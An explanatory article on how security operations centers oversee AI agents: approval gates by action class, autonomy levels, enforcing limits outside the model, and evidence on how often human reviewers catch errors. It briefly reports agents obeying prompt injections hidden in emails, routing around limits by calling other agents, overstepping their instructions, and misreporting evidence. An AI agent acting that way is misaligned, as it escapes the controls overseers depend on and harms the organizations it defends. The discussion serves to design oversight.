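# Human oversight of AI in security operations: when checks on its outputs can be reduced, and how a failing system is stopped

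## Security operations and the points where AI makes or proposes a decision

A security operations center (SOC) is the team and tools an organization uses to watch its computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Most of its work starts with alerts, which are automatic notices that something on a laptop, server or account looks wrong. Alert triage means deciding whether an alert shows a real attack, is harmless, or needs more investigation. Many SOCs now give part of this work to AI security agents, which use an AI model and tools to investigate alerts or take security actions. Human oversight means that a person checks what the agent concludes or does, and can stop it when it goes wrong.

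*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of staff. Tier 1 analysts do the first triage, tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier 3 analysts do forensics and look for attackers.

Security analysts work with three main kinds of tool. Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers log data from across a network in one place and analyzes it, according to *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency. Analysts query the logs, or the software runs queries on a schedule, and the results appear as dashboards, reports or alerts. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools monitor individual laptops and servers and can disconnect a machine from the network. Security orchestration,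 automation and response (SOAR) software runs playbooks, which are prewritten sets of automated response steps, such as isolating the source of an event. The Australian Signals Directorate says these automated actions complement human responders rather than replace them. An AI agent is more flexible than a playbook but harder to predict, because it chooses each step based on the result of the last one, while a playbook follows the same script whenever its conditions are met.

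### One alert from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, someone signs in to an accountant's work account at 3:12 a.m. from a country where she has never worked. The password is correct, and somebody has approved the confirmation prompt on her phone.

Detection comes first. The sign-in service writes a log entry, the SIEM collects it, and a rule that compares sign-in locations raises an alert. AI can already make a decision here if a trained model replaces the rule and scores the sign-in, because a score below the threshold raises no alert and nobody is notified. An agent can also recommend changing the rule, for example by adding an exception for staff who travel. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on how teams maintain detection rules, distinguishes this from triage because triage deals with alerts a rule has already raised, while narrowing the rule permanently removes future ones.

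The next step is triage, which means finding out whether the sign-in has an innocent explanation. Most of the effort goes into gathering context. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the team built for this during 14 months in a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. The agent looks up the reputation of the outside address, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that communicated with it, and matches that machine to a hardware record, and the record to a person. For the accountant, the useful facts would be whether the address belongs to a commercial privacy service, whether she is traveling, and whether she has used the device before. The agent then recommends or decides whether to close the alert, pass it on, or keep looking.

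Suppose nothing explains the sign-in. The investigation turns to what the intruder did, and reveals a new mailbox rule that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside address. At this stage the AI decides which logs to search, how far back to go, and when it has seen enough. These decisions are easy to overlook, but *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on them. The study ran five agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a replayed attack. One design, which searches step by step, dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% of those for which at least one search returned something. An agent that looked for the mailbox rule in the wrong log would find nothing, and might well treat that as a sign that the account was safe.

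Containment is any action that limits an attack. Here the SOC could end the open session, disable the account, or isolate the accountant's laptop. An agent can recommend one of these actions, carry it out once a person agrees, or carry it out alone. Choosing an action takes a separate judgment from deciding that the sign-in was hostile. For example, disabling the account stops both the intruder and the accountant, who may have to run the payroll at nine.

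In recovery the team resets the password, deletes the forwarding rule, gives the accountant her access back and closes the ticket. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists uses for AI at this stage that include planning the order of restoration, checking restored systems against a known baseline and triggering recovery playbooks. It calls for human approval for destructive or irreversible steps such as rolling back data. An AI can also wrongly report that the intruder no longer has a way in.

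### Findings, proposed actions and completed actions

A person overseeing the agent in this story could be checking a finding ("this alert is harmless"), a proposed action ("disable this account") or an action the agent has already taken. Validation, a person's check that an AI output is correct, requires different knowledge in each case. For a finding, the analyst reads the evidence behind it. For a proposed action, she also needs to know what depends on the account or machine, which the logs may not show. For a completed action, she checks the systems to see what changed and whether she can reverse it, but by then any harm has begun. An approval gate, which holds an action until a person allows it, works only before the action is taken.

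Analysts treat the agent's findings and its proposed actions differently. Banstola and colleagues compared the agent's draft reports with the final reports analysts filed on 108 tickets. The analysts kept some or all of the draft text on 91% of tickets, agreed with the agent's verdict on 67%, and kept its recommended action on 69%. On the other 34 tickets, they removed the recommended action, usually while keeping nearly all of the investigation, and never added an action the agent had not suggested.

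Many of the disagreements arose because analysts had local knowledge that the agent could not get from its tools. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from one detection signature, for a kind of network tunnel that looks odd in isolation but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. These numbers do not measure accuracy, because analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and read its draft before deciding, and three of the six analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets. They do show that approval of an agent's write-up is weak evidence that its recommended actions are sound.

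Banstola and colleagues also gave their agent read-only tools, so that a bad run would waste an investigation but change nothing in the systems. This protects against wrong actions, but much less against a wrong finding that an analyst believes.

### False alarms, missed attacks and the closed alert

A false alarm is an alert about harmless activity. A missed attack is one that the SOC fails to act on, either because no tool raised an alert or because someone dismissed it.

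Yang, Chen and colleagues divide alerts more finely in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* They use "false positive" only for harmless activity that a tool wrongly labels an attack. A "benign trigger" is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate business explanation, such as a company knowingly running an outdated program. An "attack attempt" is hostile activity that fails, while a "true attack" compromises a system or does damage. If the accountant had been checking her mail on holiday, her sign-in would have been a benign trigger.

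Most alerts are false alarms because attacks are rare, and better tools only partly solve this problem. If 100 out of a million events belong to attacks, a detector that flags 99% of those 100 and 1% of the rest will raise 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about one alert in a hundred is real. *The Exclusion Ratchet* credits this result to Stefan Axelsson and treats the rest of the literature on alert overload as a response to it.

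Closing an alert looks safer than it is because so few alerts are true attacks. Yang and colleagues studied more than 115 million network alerts from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, and could link only 0.01% of them to true attacks. A SOC that closed all of those alerts unread would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Closing an alert is also a decision, and usually the last one anyone makes about it. If an agent wrongly disables an employee's account, the employee soon calls the help desk, but a wrongly closed alert looks like thousands of correct closures. The error comes to light only if someone reopens the ticket or the attack later does visible damage. Many teams also don't check for these errors. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), a survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the training organization SANS, found that 25%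 track the share of real threats their AI catches, while 45% track savings in time and cost.

In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, all five designs for AI agents wrongly dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The result is less serious than it sounds, because the agents ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that is far behind current ones, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from scanning, where an attacker probes a website for weaknesses before any break-in. The researchers also built a sixth design on the same model, in which one agent challenges the proposed verdict and another requires stronger evidence for a dismissal than for an escalation. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, but sent 18.4% of all alerts to a person, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. So a good part of the failure came from how the designers had organized the work, and fixing it required people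 to review more alerts.

### In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it takes effect: the agent proposes disabling the accountant's account and waits. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in, so the agent disables the account at 3:14 and an analyst watching the console can reverse it. With the human out of the loop, the agent acts and nobody is watching closely enough to intervene, though someone may read a summary in the morning. (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, divide the same range into five autonomy levels, from manual to fully autonomous.)

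These positions describe a kind of decision better than they describe a whole SOC. The same agent may close low-severity alerts with nobody monitoring it but need a person's approval to act on an account. Acting without a person is also neither new nor specific to AI. Since 2020, the supercomputing center's SOC has used a router that automatically blocks the addresses behind some of its alerts.

### Why full checking is under pressure

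The usual argument against having a person check everything is that there are too many alerts, but published counts differ by a factor of more than a thousand. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for the vendor Prophet Security, puts the median organization at roughly 100 alerts a day. Techzine, a trade news site, reported a survey average of 2,992 a day in 2025, down from 3,832 the year before. A Ponemon Institute study found 4,330 a day, with seven staff to handle them and 37% investigated, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations, paid for that study. The supercomputing center, with a SOC of nine people, logged between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. That range comes from logs rather than a questionnaire, but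 it covers one unusually open research network and counts raw network alerts, many of which would never reach an analyst's queue elsewhere.

Which figure applies to a given SOC matters a great deal. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automated attack investigation, reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. At that pace 100 alerts fill two to four working shifts, which a modest team could manage. At 4,330 alerts, even 10 minutes each comes to about 90 shifts a day. The second sum overstates the load, since most alerts are less serious and quicker to settle, but no plausible correction brings it down to seven people. The argument from volume is strong for large SOCs and fairly weak for small ones. (Attack speed is a separate pressure, and does not depend on the size of the queue.)

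Estimates of the share of false alarms also vary. Mohsin and colleagues cite two second-hand figures in the same article, "up to 99%" and "as much as 80%". Yang and colleagues classed 49% of their alerts as benign triggers and at least 27% as failed attack attempts. Whether a failed attempt counts as a false alarm depends on the definition used.

Still, the surveys all report that many alerts get no human attention. Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) puts the uninvestigated share at nearly half, and Techzine's survey puts it at 63%. Microsoft also sells SOC software, so its figure warrants some caution. If the figures are even roughly right, the realistic alternative to an unchecked AI verdict is often no verdict, and a fair comparison has to use that as its baseline.

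### How far SOCs let AI act in 2026

The most direct evidence is *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 security leaders in 14 countries by Darktrace, a company that sells AI security products. In the survey, 14% of respondents said that AI in their SOC can act independently, including some remediation, 70% said it can act with human approval, and 13% said it only recommends. Among chief information security officers, 18% reported independent action, compared with 9% of threat analysts, who are presumably closer to the work. A smaller share of AI users in Bromiley's survey, 7%, called their deployment fully autonomous, though that question was about how mature the deployment was.

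Many more SOCs use AI than let it act independently, and their use is often informal. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined SOC workflow. Among the 43% who use them outside a defined workflow, whether anyone validates the output is largely up to the individual analyst. Darktrace's 14% may also undercount unaided decisions, because its survey question mentions remediation but not closing alerts. A SOC whose AI needs approval to disable an account but closes alerts on its own could truthfully have placed itself among the 70%.

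## Choosing how much approval each kind of action needs

An approval scheme lists the kinds of action an agent can take and specifies which ones need a person's approval first. To build one, a SOC sorts the agent's work into these kinds and judges how much harm a mistake in each could do.

### Splitting the work by stage

Early research on automation used a single scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's version had ten levels, from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) let the level differ across four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting. When the accountant's account shows a strange sign-in, an agent could collect the logs and check her travel plans unsupervised, then recommend that an analyst disable the account.

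The usual reason for more caution at the later stages is that a person can still catch a bad analysis before it changes anything. According to training slides hosted by NASA, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, partly because people lose track of what is going on. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An analyst who no longer gathers the evidence knows less about the case when the approval request arrives.

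Dividing work by stage doesn't by itself show a SOC where the danger is. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* (Yaich, Balondrade et al.) sorts 29 SOC functions by how much thought, attention and coordination each demands of people. It rates choosing a remedy as slow, demanding teamwork, and executing a security action as easy and therefore a strong candidate for automation. That makes sense if people have already chosen the action well. But the effort an action takes is a poor guide to the harm it can do, since disabling the wrong account takes only one click.

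### The levels and classes of the Security Autonomy Matrix

"Acting" is also too broad a category, since it covers both adding a note to a ticket and erasing a mailbox. The Security Autonomy Matrix, which the security specialist Lenny Zeltser published in August 2026 and summarized for SANS, is a table that divides actions by how much harm a mistake would do. It has a row for each workflow in which the agent's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row records how independently the agent may act, who is accountable for it, where a person can approve or reverse its actions, what harm remains possible, and when the team must reconsider that permission.

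Zeltser adapted his five autonomy levels from those that the engineering body SAE defined for self-driving cars:

| Level | Name | Who acts, and when a person checks |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Manual | A person does all the work, without AI. |
| L1 | Advisory | The AI recommends or drafts, and a person carries out every action. |
| L2 | Supervised | The AI performs each action after a person approves it. |
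| L3 | Conditional | The AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions. |
| L4 | Independent | The AI acts alone, and a person audits its actions afterward. |

At L2, a human is in the loop and approves each action before the agent takes it. The biggest increase in authority comes at L3, where the agent first acts without approval for each action. A human is still on the loop, monitoring the agent and able to intervene. L4 may have no human monitoring until the audit.

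The team then sets a level separately for each of five classes of action:

- **Read** means querying data such as logs, tickets and mailboxes. A wrong read changes nothing, though it can expose sensitive information.
- **Write** means changing something that the agent can put back.
- **Send** means communicating with anyone outside the team that runs the agent. Nobody can unsend a message.
- **Spend** means committing money, cloud capacity or other resources, which an agent can use up before anyone looks.
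- **Delete** means removing something, or destroying information that comes back only from a saved copy or by rebuilding it.

One of Zeltser's sample rows covers a bug bounty program, in which a company pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. The agent reads reports at L4, labels them and closes exact duplicates at L3, replies to researchers at L2, and recommends payments at L1. A single level for the whole agent would either hold up the labeling or let the agent reply to researchers unsupervised. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* makes a similar point using only read and write access. An agent that can change data but needs approval poses a different risk from one that can only read data but runs by itself, and a scheme that merges access with autonomy cannot distinguish the two.

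### Telling a write from a delete

Sends and spends are easy to recognize, but writes and deletes are harder to tell apart. In Zeltser's test, the team lists every change the action makes inside the system the agent is acting on, then asks whether the agent could undo each one in that same system, using the authority it already has and no saved copy. The action is a write if the agent could undo every change, and a delete otherwise.

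Isolating a computer is a write action because the EDR tool that cuts the machine off from the network can also reconnect it. Disabling an account is also a write action because the account can be re-enabled.

Killing a process (a running program) counts as a delete, because whatever the program held in memory is lost even if the system restarts it. This is true of both a stuck web server and a program an attacker planted, but in the second case the lost memory may have been the only evidence of what the attacker did.

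Quarantining a file is also a deletion. The tool removes the file from its original location and keeps a copy in a separate store for a set number of days, so restoring the file depends on that copy. Purging mail is a deletion too, and any quarantine the team keeps holds saved copies.

So quarantining one file is in the same class as erasing a mailbox, and cutting a server off the network is in the same class as editing a ticket. Zeltser has a good reason for ignoring saved copies. If a safeguard could change an action's class, a team could relabel a dangerous action by adding a backup, and the label would be wrong if the backup failed. As a result, the class alone cannot determine how much approval an action needs. For example, a team might reasonably let an agent kill stuck services by itself but require approval before it kills a suspicious program.

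When a command combines actions from several classes, the lowest of their levels applies. For example, if writes are at L3 and sends at L2, a playbook that disables the accountant's account and emails her bank waits for a person before doing either. The same rule applies to scripts, which the team classifies by their effects. When nobody can predict a script's effects, every class it might touch drops to L2 or lower, and a person inspects each run. An agent that writes a new script at every step could therefore generate constant approval requests. Giving it a small set of narrow tools with known effects avoids most of them.

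### Deciding where to put the gate

In the matrix, whether an action needs approval depends on its blast radius (how much damage it could do if it were wrong) and its reversibility (whether someone can undo it before the damage spreads). A person must approve an action if it couldn't be undone in time. This is stricter than the test for writes, which depends only on whether the write can be undone at all.

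The same kind of action can need different levels of approval in different circumstances. Isolating the accountant's laptop at 3:14 a.m. does little harm if the help desk can release it before she starts work. Isolating a domain controller, the server that checks everyone's passwords, is the same kind of write in the same tool, but it could soon stop a whole company from signing in. eSentire's *Response Orchestration*, a page about the security vendor's own product, describes letting customers name the machines and users that automated responses should never touch, such as domain controllers and production databases. An approval scheme therefore needs to record which targets an action may affect, and some actions that the agent may not take even with approval.

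A team can also change the action so that it needs less supervision. In his SANS summary, Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing messages from mailboxes. If the agent deletes messages permanently, a person should approve each deletion, but if it moves them to a quarantine where an administrator can restore them, the team can let it handle routine removals alone. The removal still counts as a delete, but because it can be undone, the team has a reason to grant it a higher level of autonomy.

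This works only while the copy exists. If the quarantine keeps messages for 14 days and the agent removes a real contract while its recipient is away for three weeks, the mistake is permanent by the time anyone finds it.

An older approach gives more weight to the benefit of acting quickly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes it in *Applying Low Regret Methodology for Response to Indicators*, a white paper, since archived, on automated responses to signs of an attack, such as a known hostile address. CISA calls a response "low-regret" if it is extremely unlikely to disrupt operations, even if the intelligence behind it is wrong. This test is useful because a team can apply it without knowing how accurate the agent is. Blocking an outside address that no employee or system ever contacts would probably pass. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's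 *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) notes that people have long accepted such actions from antivirus software.

The low-regret method compares that regret with the benefit of acting. The matrix's measures, blast radius and reversibility, cover the harm from a wrong action but not the harm from waiting. While a request to disable the accountant's account waits for approval at 3 a.m., the intruder's forwarding rule keeps copying her invoices. Zeltser's sample row for isolating computers partly allows for this. An analyst approves each isolation at first, but after three months of accurate isolations, the team can let the agent isolate a few workstations by itself when a detection is high-confidence. A team that considered only the two measures could easily require approval where the delay would do more harm than the occasional mistake.

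A SOC need not have many approval gates. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) made through the company's public interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. If security work were similar, a SOC could require approval for every irreversible action and still let nearly all actions run without it.

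The similarity is doubtful because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and containment involves killing more processes and removing more files than most programming does. Anthropic also had its model, Claude, classify the calls one at a time, so the figure cannot show whether a series of reversible steps added up to lasting damage. The share depends heavily on the definition, since a strict reader of Zeltser's test would count every killed process.

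### Setting autonomy with a formula

Mohsin and colleagues calculate a level instead of assigning one by class. They score the complexity of a task (C), its risk (R) and the analysts' trust in the AI (T) from 0 to 1, and define autonomy as

A = 1 − (aC + bR)(1 − T)

where a and b are weights between 0 and 1. Human involvement is whatever remains, or 1 − A. Trust is a weighted average of how well the AI explains itself, how well it has performed, and how certain it is. So complexity and risk pull autonomy down, and trust reduces their pull.

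For a moderately simple but risky task, with C at 0.4, R at 0.8 and both weights at 0.5, the bracket comes to 0.6. With trust at 0.7, autonomy is 1 − 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.82. That falls in the gap between the paper's Level 3 (0.7 to 0.8), at which the AI acts alone and analysts step in for exceptions, and its Level 4 (0.9 to 1.0), which is close to full autonomy.

The gap is easy to repair, but the formula's behavior at high trust is a more serious problem. With complexity and risk at their maximum of 1, the weights still at 0.5, and trust at 0.9, autonomy is 0.9, which is Level 4. The formula would let a highly trusted agent take the most dangerous action in the SOC with almost no oversight, and at full trust, risk no longer affects the result. The trust score can also be high without good performance. With its three parts weighted equally, an AI that explains itself perfectly and is never uncertain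 scores 0.8 even if its performance rates only 0.4.

(The weights need a further constraint as well. If both are 1, a maximally complex and risky task with no trust gives an autonomy of −1, on a scale that is supposed to start at 0.)

Zeltser's gate rule is safer here, because an agent's good record doesn't bring back a deleted mailbox. But he doesn't always follow the rule. In his sample row for cleaning up firewall rules, the agent can be allowed to delete rules permanently without approval after two trouble-free quarters.

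Mohsin and colleagues illustrate their framework with CyberAlly, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models. They tested it in a simulated SOC defending a seaport. In each exercise, ten defenders faced four attackers, who tried to falsify readings from depth sensors, disrupt a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and derail the port's automated trains. CyberAlly sorted alerts, gathered evidence and proposed responses. Analysts checked everything it flagged at first, but as they came to trust it, they let it do more alone, including isolating some computers.

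The share of false positives reportedly fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. This is fair evidence that analysts can work with such an assistant and gradually hand routine work over to it.

The CyberAlly study doesn't test the formula, because it gives no measured values for complexity, risk or trust and doesn't compare teams that worked at different autonomy levels. It also doesn't describe the baseline behind the "before" figures, so it is hard to separate the assistant's contribution from the effects of practice or easier attacks. Analysts sometimes had to reverse unintended blocks made by CyberAlly. How often that happened and how long each block lasted would be better evidence for choosing an autonomy level than the time saved.

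### What the schemes leave to judgment

Zeltser describes wrong writes as recoverable "once someone notices them", but some are much less likely to be noticed than others. Closing an alert is a write by his test because the agent can reopen the ticket with one command. Wrong closures rarely come to light, though, and if the alert concerned a real intruder, the intruder could copy the company's files before anyone reopened the ticket.

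Slow failures cause the same difficulty. In the firewall example, the agent turns off any rule that has gone unused for 90 days, and an engineer later approves its permanent removal. A rule used only for an annual tax filing would look unused for most of the year. Turning it off would break nothing until the filing was due, and by then the engineer might have approved the deletion because nobody had complained. The estimated time to undo a mistake would be more realistic if it included the time to discover it, which could be months for this rule.

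The test also considers only changes inside the system where the agent acts. Granting someone access to a folder counts as a write because the agent can withdraw the permission, but withdrawing it does not recover documents the person has already copied. Zeltser's answer is to record this as residual risk, which is sensible but works only if the person filling in the row thinks of the harm.

The levels rest on judgment too. Sheridan and Verplank used ten, while Zeltser and Mohsin's team each use five. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposed six. No experiment decided between these numbers. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with a critic that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that the models' predictions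 often don't match real life.

The schemes are still of some use, because two managers who disagree about whether isolation should be at L2 or L3 can argue about a named action, its targets and the time it takes to reverse. But each entry in the table is someone's decision, and the neat grid can make it look more like a measurement than it is.

### Enforcing the gate outside the model

Many teams have not written down how much approval each kind of action needs. In Bromiley's survey, 39% of organizations said they used generative AI for security work informally, with no policy, and 41% said they used it under a strict policy.

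A written policy cannot enforce approval by itself. If an agent's instructions say "ask before deleting anything", the model will usually comply, but it also decides whether the instruction applies. It can misjudge what a command will delete, or follow a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email it reads. If its account has permission to delete, nothing else prevents the deletion.

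A working gate therefore sits outside the model, in the permissions of the systems the agent uses and in ordinary software that checks its requests. The team would remove the phishing agent's right to permanently delete messages and give that right to a separate service. To have messages deleted, the agent would submit a request. The service would check the request against the rules, put it in a queue, and show an analyst exactly which messages would be deleted. If she approved, the service would delete only those messages. The agent must have no way to approve its own request or to change the list afterward.

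The same software can apply limits that depend on context, such as a list of protected servers or a cap on how many workstations the agent may isolate. It can also log each request and its outcome. The agent needs its own identity so that investigators reading the logs can tell its actions from those of the analyst whose account it would otherwise use.

An agent might work on both phishing and firewall cleanup, with different rights for each. If it uses one account that holds all of those rights, the more permissive set of rights effectively applies to both jobs. Zeltser recommends a separate identity for each workflow, which the agent cannot choose for itself. Agents can also bypass their limits by calling other agents. An agent allowed to draft messages but not send them could pass its draft to a second agent that is allowed to send, so the system has to check the authority of the agent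 that made the original request.

Existing products don't always allow such fine control. Microsoft's Outlook separates permission to send mail from permission to read and change it. Google's Gmail has a send-only permission, but its broader permissions combine sending with reading. Zeltser reports that few products can require approval for one class of action while letting another run without it. If a product can't do this and no manual check takes its place, he advises lowering the agent's autonomy to a level the team can enforce. That might mean giving the phishing agent read-only access and having a person delete the messages it finds.

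## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

An approval gate puts a request in front of a person, but it can't make her notice that the request is wrong.

A useful measure of human review is the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer stops. If an agent makes E errors and the catch rate is c, then E × (1 − c) errors get through. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 account lockouts in a year and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 10 through, while one who catches 10% lets 45 through. In either case, the SOC could truthfully tell an auditor that a person had approved every lockout, so that statement is not evidence of a high catch rate.

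### Approving out of habit

The most direct measurement comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%.

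At least three weaknesses could explain that number. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Loss of vigilance is the decline in attention during long periods of monitoring. Approval fatigue is the habit of clicking "approve" that people develop when prompts are frequent and nearly all harmless. The experiment can't fully separate them. Isolating automation bias, for example, would have required a group that reviewed the same commands from a human colleague.

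Anthropic's experiment gives some evidence that reviewers' attention declines. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether the experimenters randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If they didn't, part of the drop may come from testers who clicked quickly from the start and so reached their fiftieth prompt sooner.

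Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its engineering post from around the feature's launch, puts the figure at 93%. These are not SOC data, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. The planted command is much better evidence because the right response was to refuse it.

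Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off permission checks. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An analyst who could add "always allow" rules to a containment tool might well do the same during a busy week.

It is hard to know how well the 13.6% carries over to a SOC. Analysts may be more careful than the testers, who had little to lose, because they defend their own network and answer for the result. But their task may also be harder, since the planted commands were obviously dangerous, while a wrong request to disable the accountant's account looks exactly like a right one. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, an automated checker that reviews commands in place of the user. I think the number is a good reason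 for a SOC to test its own reviewers, but it is a poor estimate of what the test would find.

 

The automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so adding their review after the checker would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Careful people may do much better than these testers. In a separate test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the checker missed 17%. Anthropic concedes that someone who already reviews every action carefully might lose protection by switching to the checker. It still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure, which would include much of what a containment agent acts on.

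### Missing errors because they are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested it with simulated clerical work. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% (3, 15 or 60 emails) were attacks. Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed. Accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the attack rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

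Sawyer and Hancock use the term "prevalence paradox" for what happens when automation removes most attacks and leaves a person worse at spotting the rest. They studied email attacks, not AI agents' mistakes, but reviewers probably also get worse at spotting an agent's mistakes as the agent improves and makes fewer of them.

In an invented example, an agent gets 20 outputs in 100 wrong and its reviewer catches 75% of the errors, so 5 get through. A better agent gets 1 in 100 wrong, and the reviewer, who now hardly ever sees an error, catches 40%. Only 0.6 errors per 100 outputs get through, so the SOC is much safer, but the reviewer now reads 250 outputs for each error she catches, up from about 7.

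The most serious error in a SOC, dismissing a real attack, is rarer than anything in the email experiment. At the supercomputing center in Illinois, Yang's team could link only 0.01% of alerts to true attacks, and an agent would wrongly dismiss only some of those.

### Whether the person improves on the AI

A reviewer can do harm by passing the AI's errors or by overruling its correct answers. If the AI is a better judge than the reviewer, the harm from overruling correct answers can easily outweigh the benefit of the errors she catches.

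In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments across many fields, according to MIT Sloan, their business school. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks. Combinations did better at creating content and in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. Because the comparison was with the better of the two, the result doesn't mean that AI help made people worse than they were by themselves.

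Judging an alert is a decision, while writing an incident report is creating content, so these results give more reason to expect gains when reviewers and the agent write reports together than when they judge alerts together. The results also suggest assigning reviewers the questions they know more about than the agent does. At the university in Banstola's study, for example, reviewers knew that students often run their own network tunnels.

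Security vendors report more favorable results. Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn’t* describes a study by the vendor Dropzone in which 148 security professionals investigated alerts with AI assistance or by hand. Those with AI were faster and more accurate. This supports using AI assistance, but it doesn't show that analysts catch most of the AI's errors, because an analyst who copied every answer from an AI that was usually right would also outperform colleagues working by hand.

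### What analysts do with AI in working SOCs

Many analysts distrust AI verdicts in principle. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a qualitative study of 25 SOC practitioners, a majority rejected language models for core security decisions such as detection and incident analysis. Most still valued them for reports and summaries. Over-reliance on the models was a central concern.

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 from May 2023 to March 2024. About 31% asked about commands, typically what a given command does, and 22% asked for help with writing. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence and want to make the decision themselves.

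A more mundane explanation for part of this is that the model was in a poor position to judge an alert. It had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. Its explanations of commands also often pointed out suspicious behavior, so analysts got opinions they hadn't asked for. The study didn't measure whether the model's answers were right or whether the analysts' decisions improved.

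The danger in AI-written summaries is often what they leave out. Banstola and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kramer and colleagues, *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, which used 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that the AI wrote alone often omitted critical details or introduced factual errors. When analysts and AI wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent. A reviewer can check a false statement against the logs, but she has to know the incident already to notice that a detail is missing.

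The university study by Banstola and colleagues is the closest look at analysts reviewing an agent's work on live tickets. The two embedded researchers first used the agent themselves, then offered it to experienced analysts for the last four months of the study.

In the first four weeks, analysts used the agent on about 1.4% of tickets. Its drafts gave lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts wouldn't rely on it, and one repeated every lookup by hand. The researchers then made the software open the page behind each lookup and attach a screenshot. In the last four weeks of the study, analysts used the agent on 47.9% of tickets.

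The screenshots worked because they made checking easy. A language model can falsely write that a reputation service flagged an address, and the only way to check that claim is to run the lookup again. The agent's model could produce only text, so a screenshot had to come from the service's own page. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of the tickets that followed the change. Other things changed over the same months, including the layout of the reports, so the screenshots may not account for all of the improvement.

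A genuine screenshot can still support a wrong conclusion. In one case, an alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background reading. The agent looked up the malware and reported it as though it were on the computer in question, although nothing connected the two. A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

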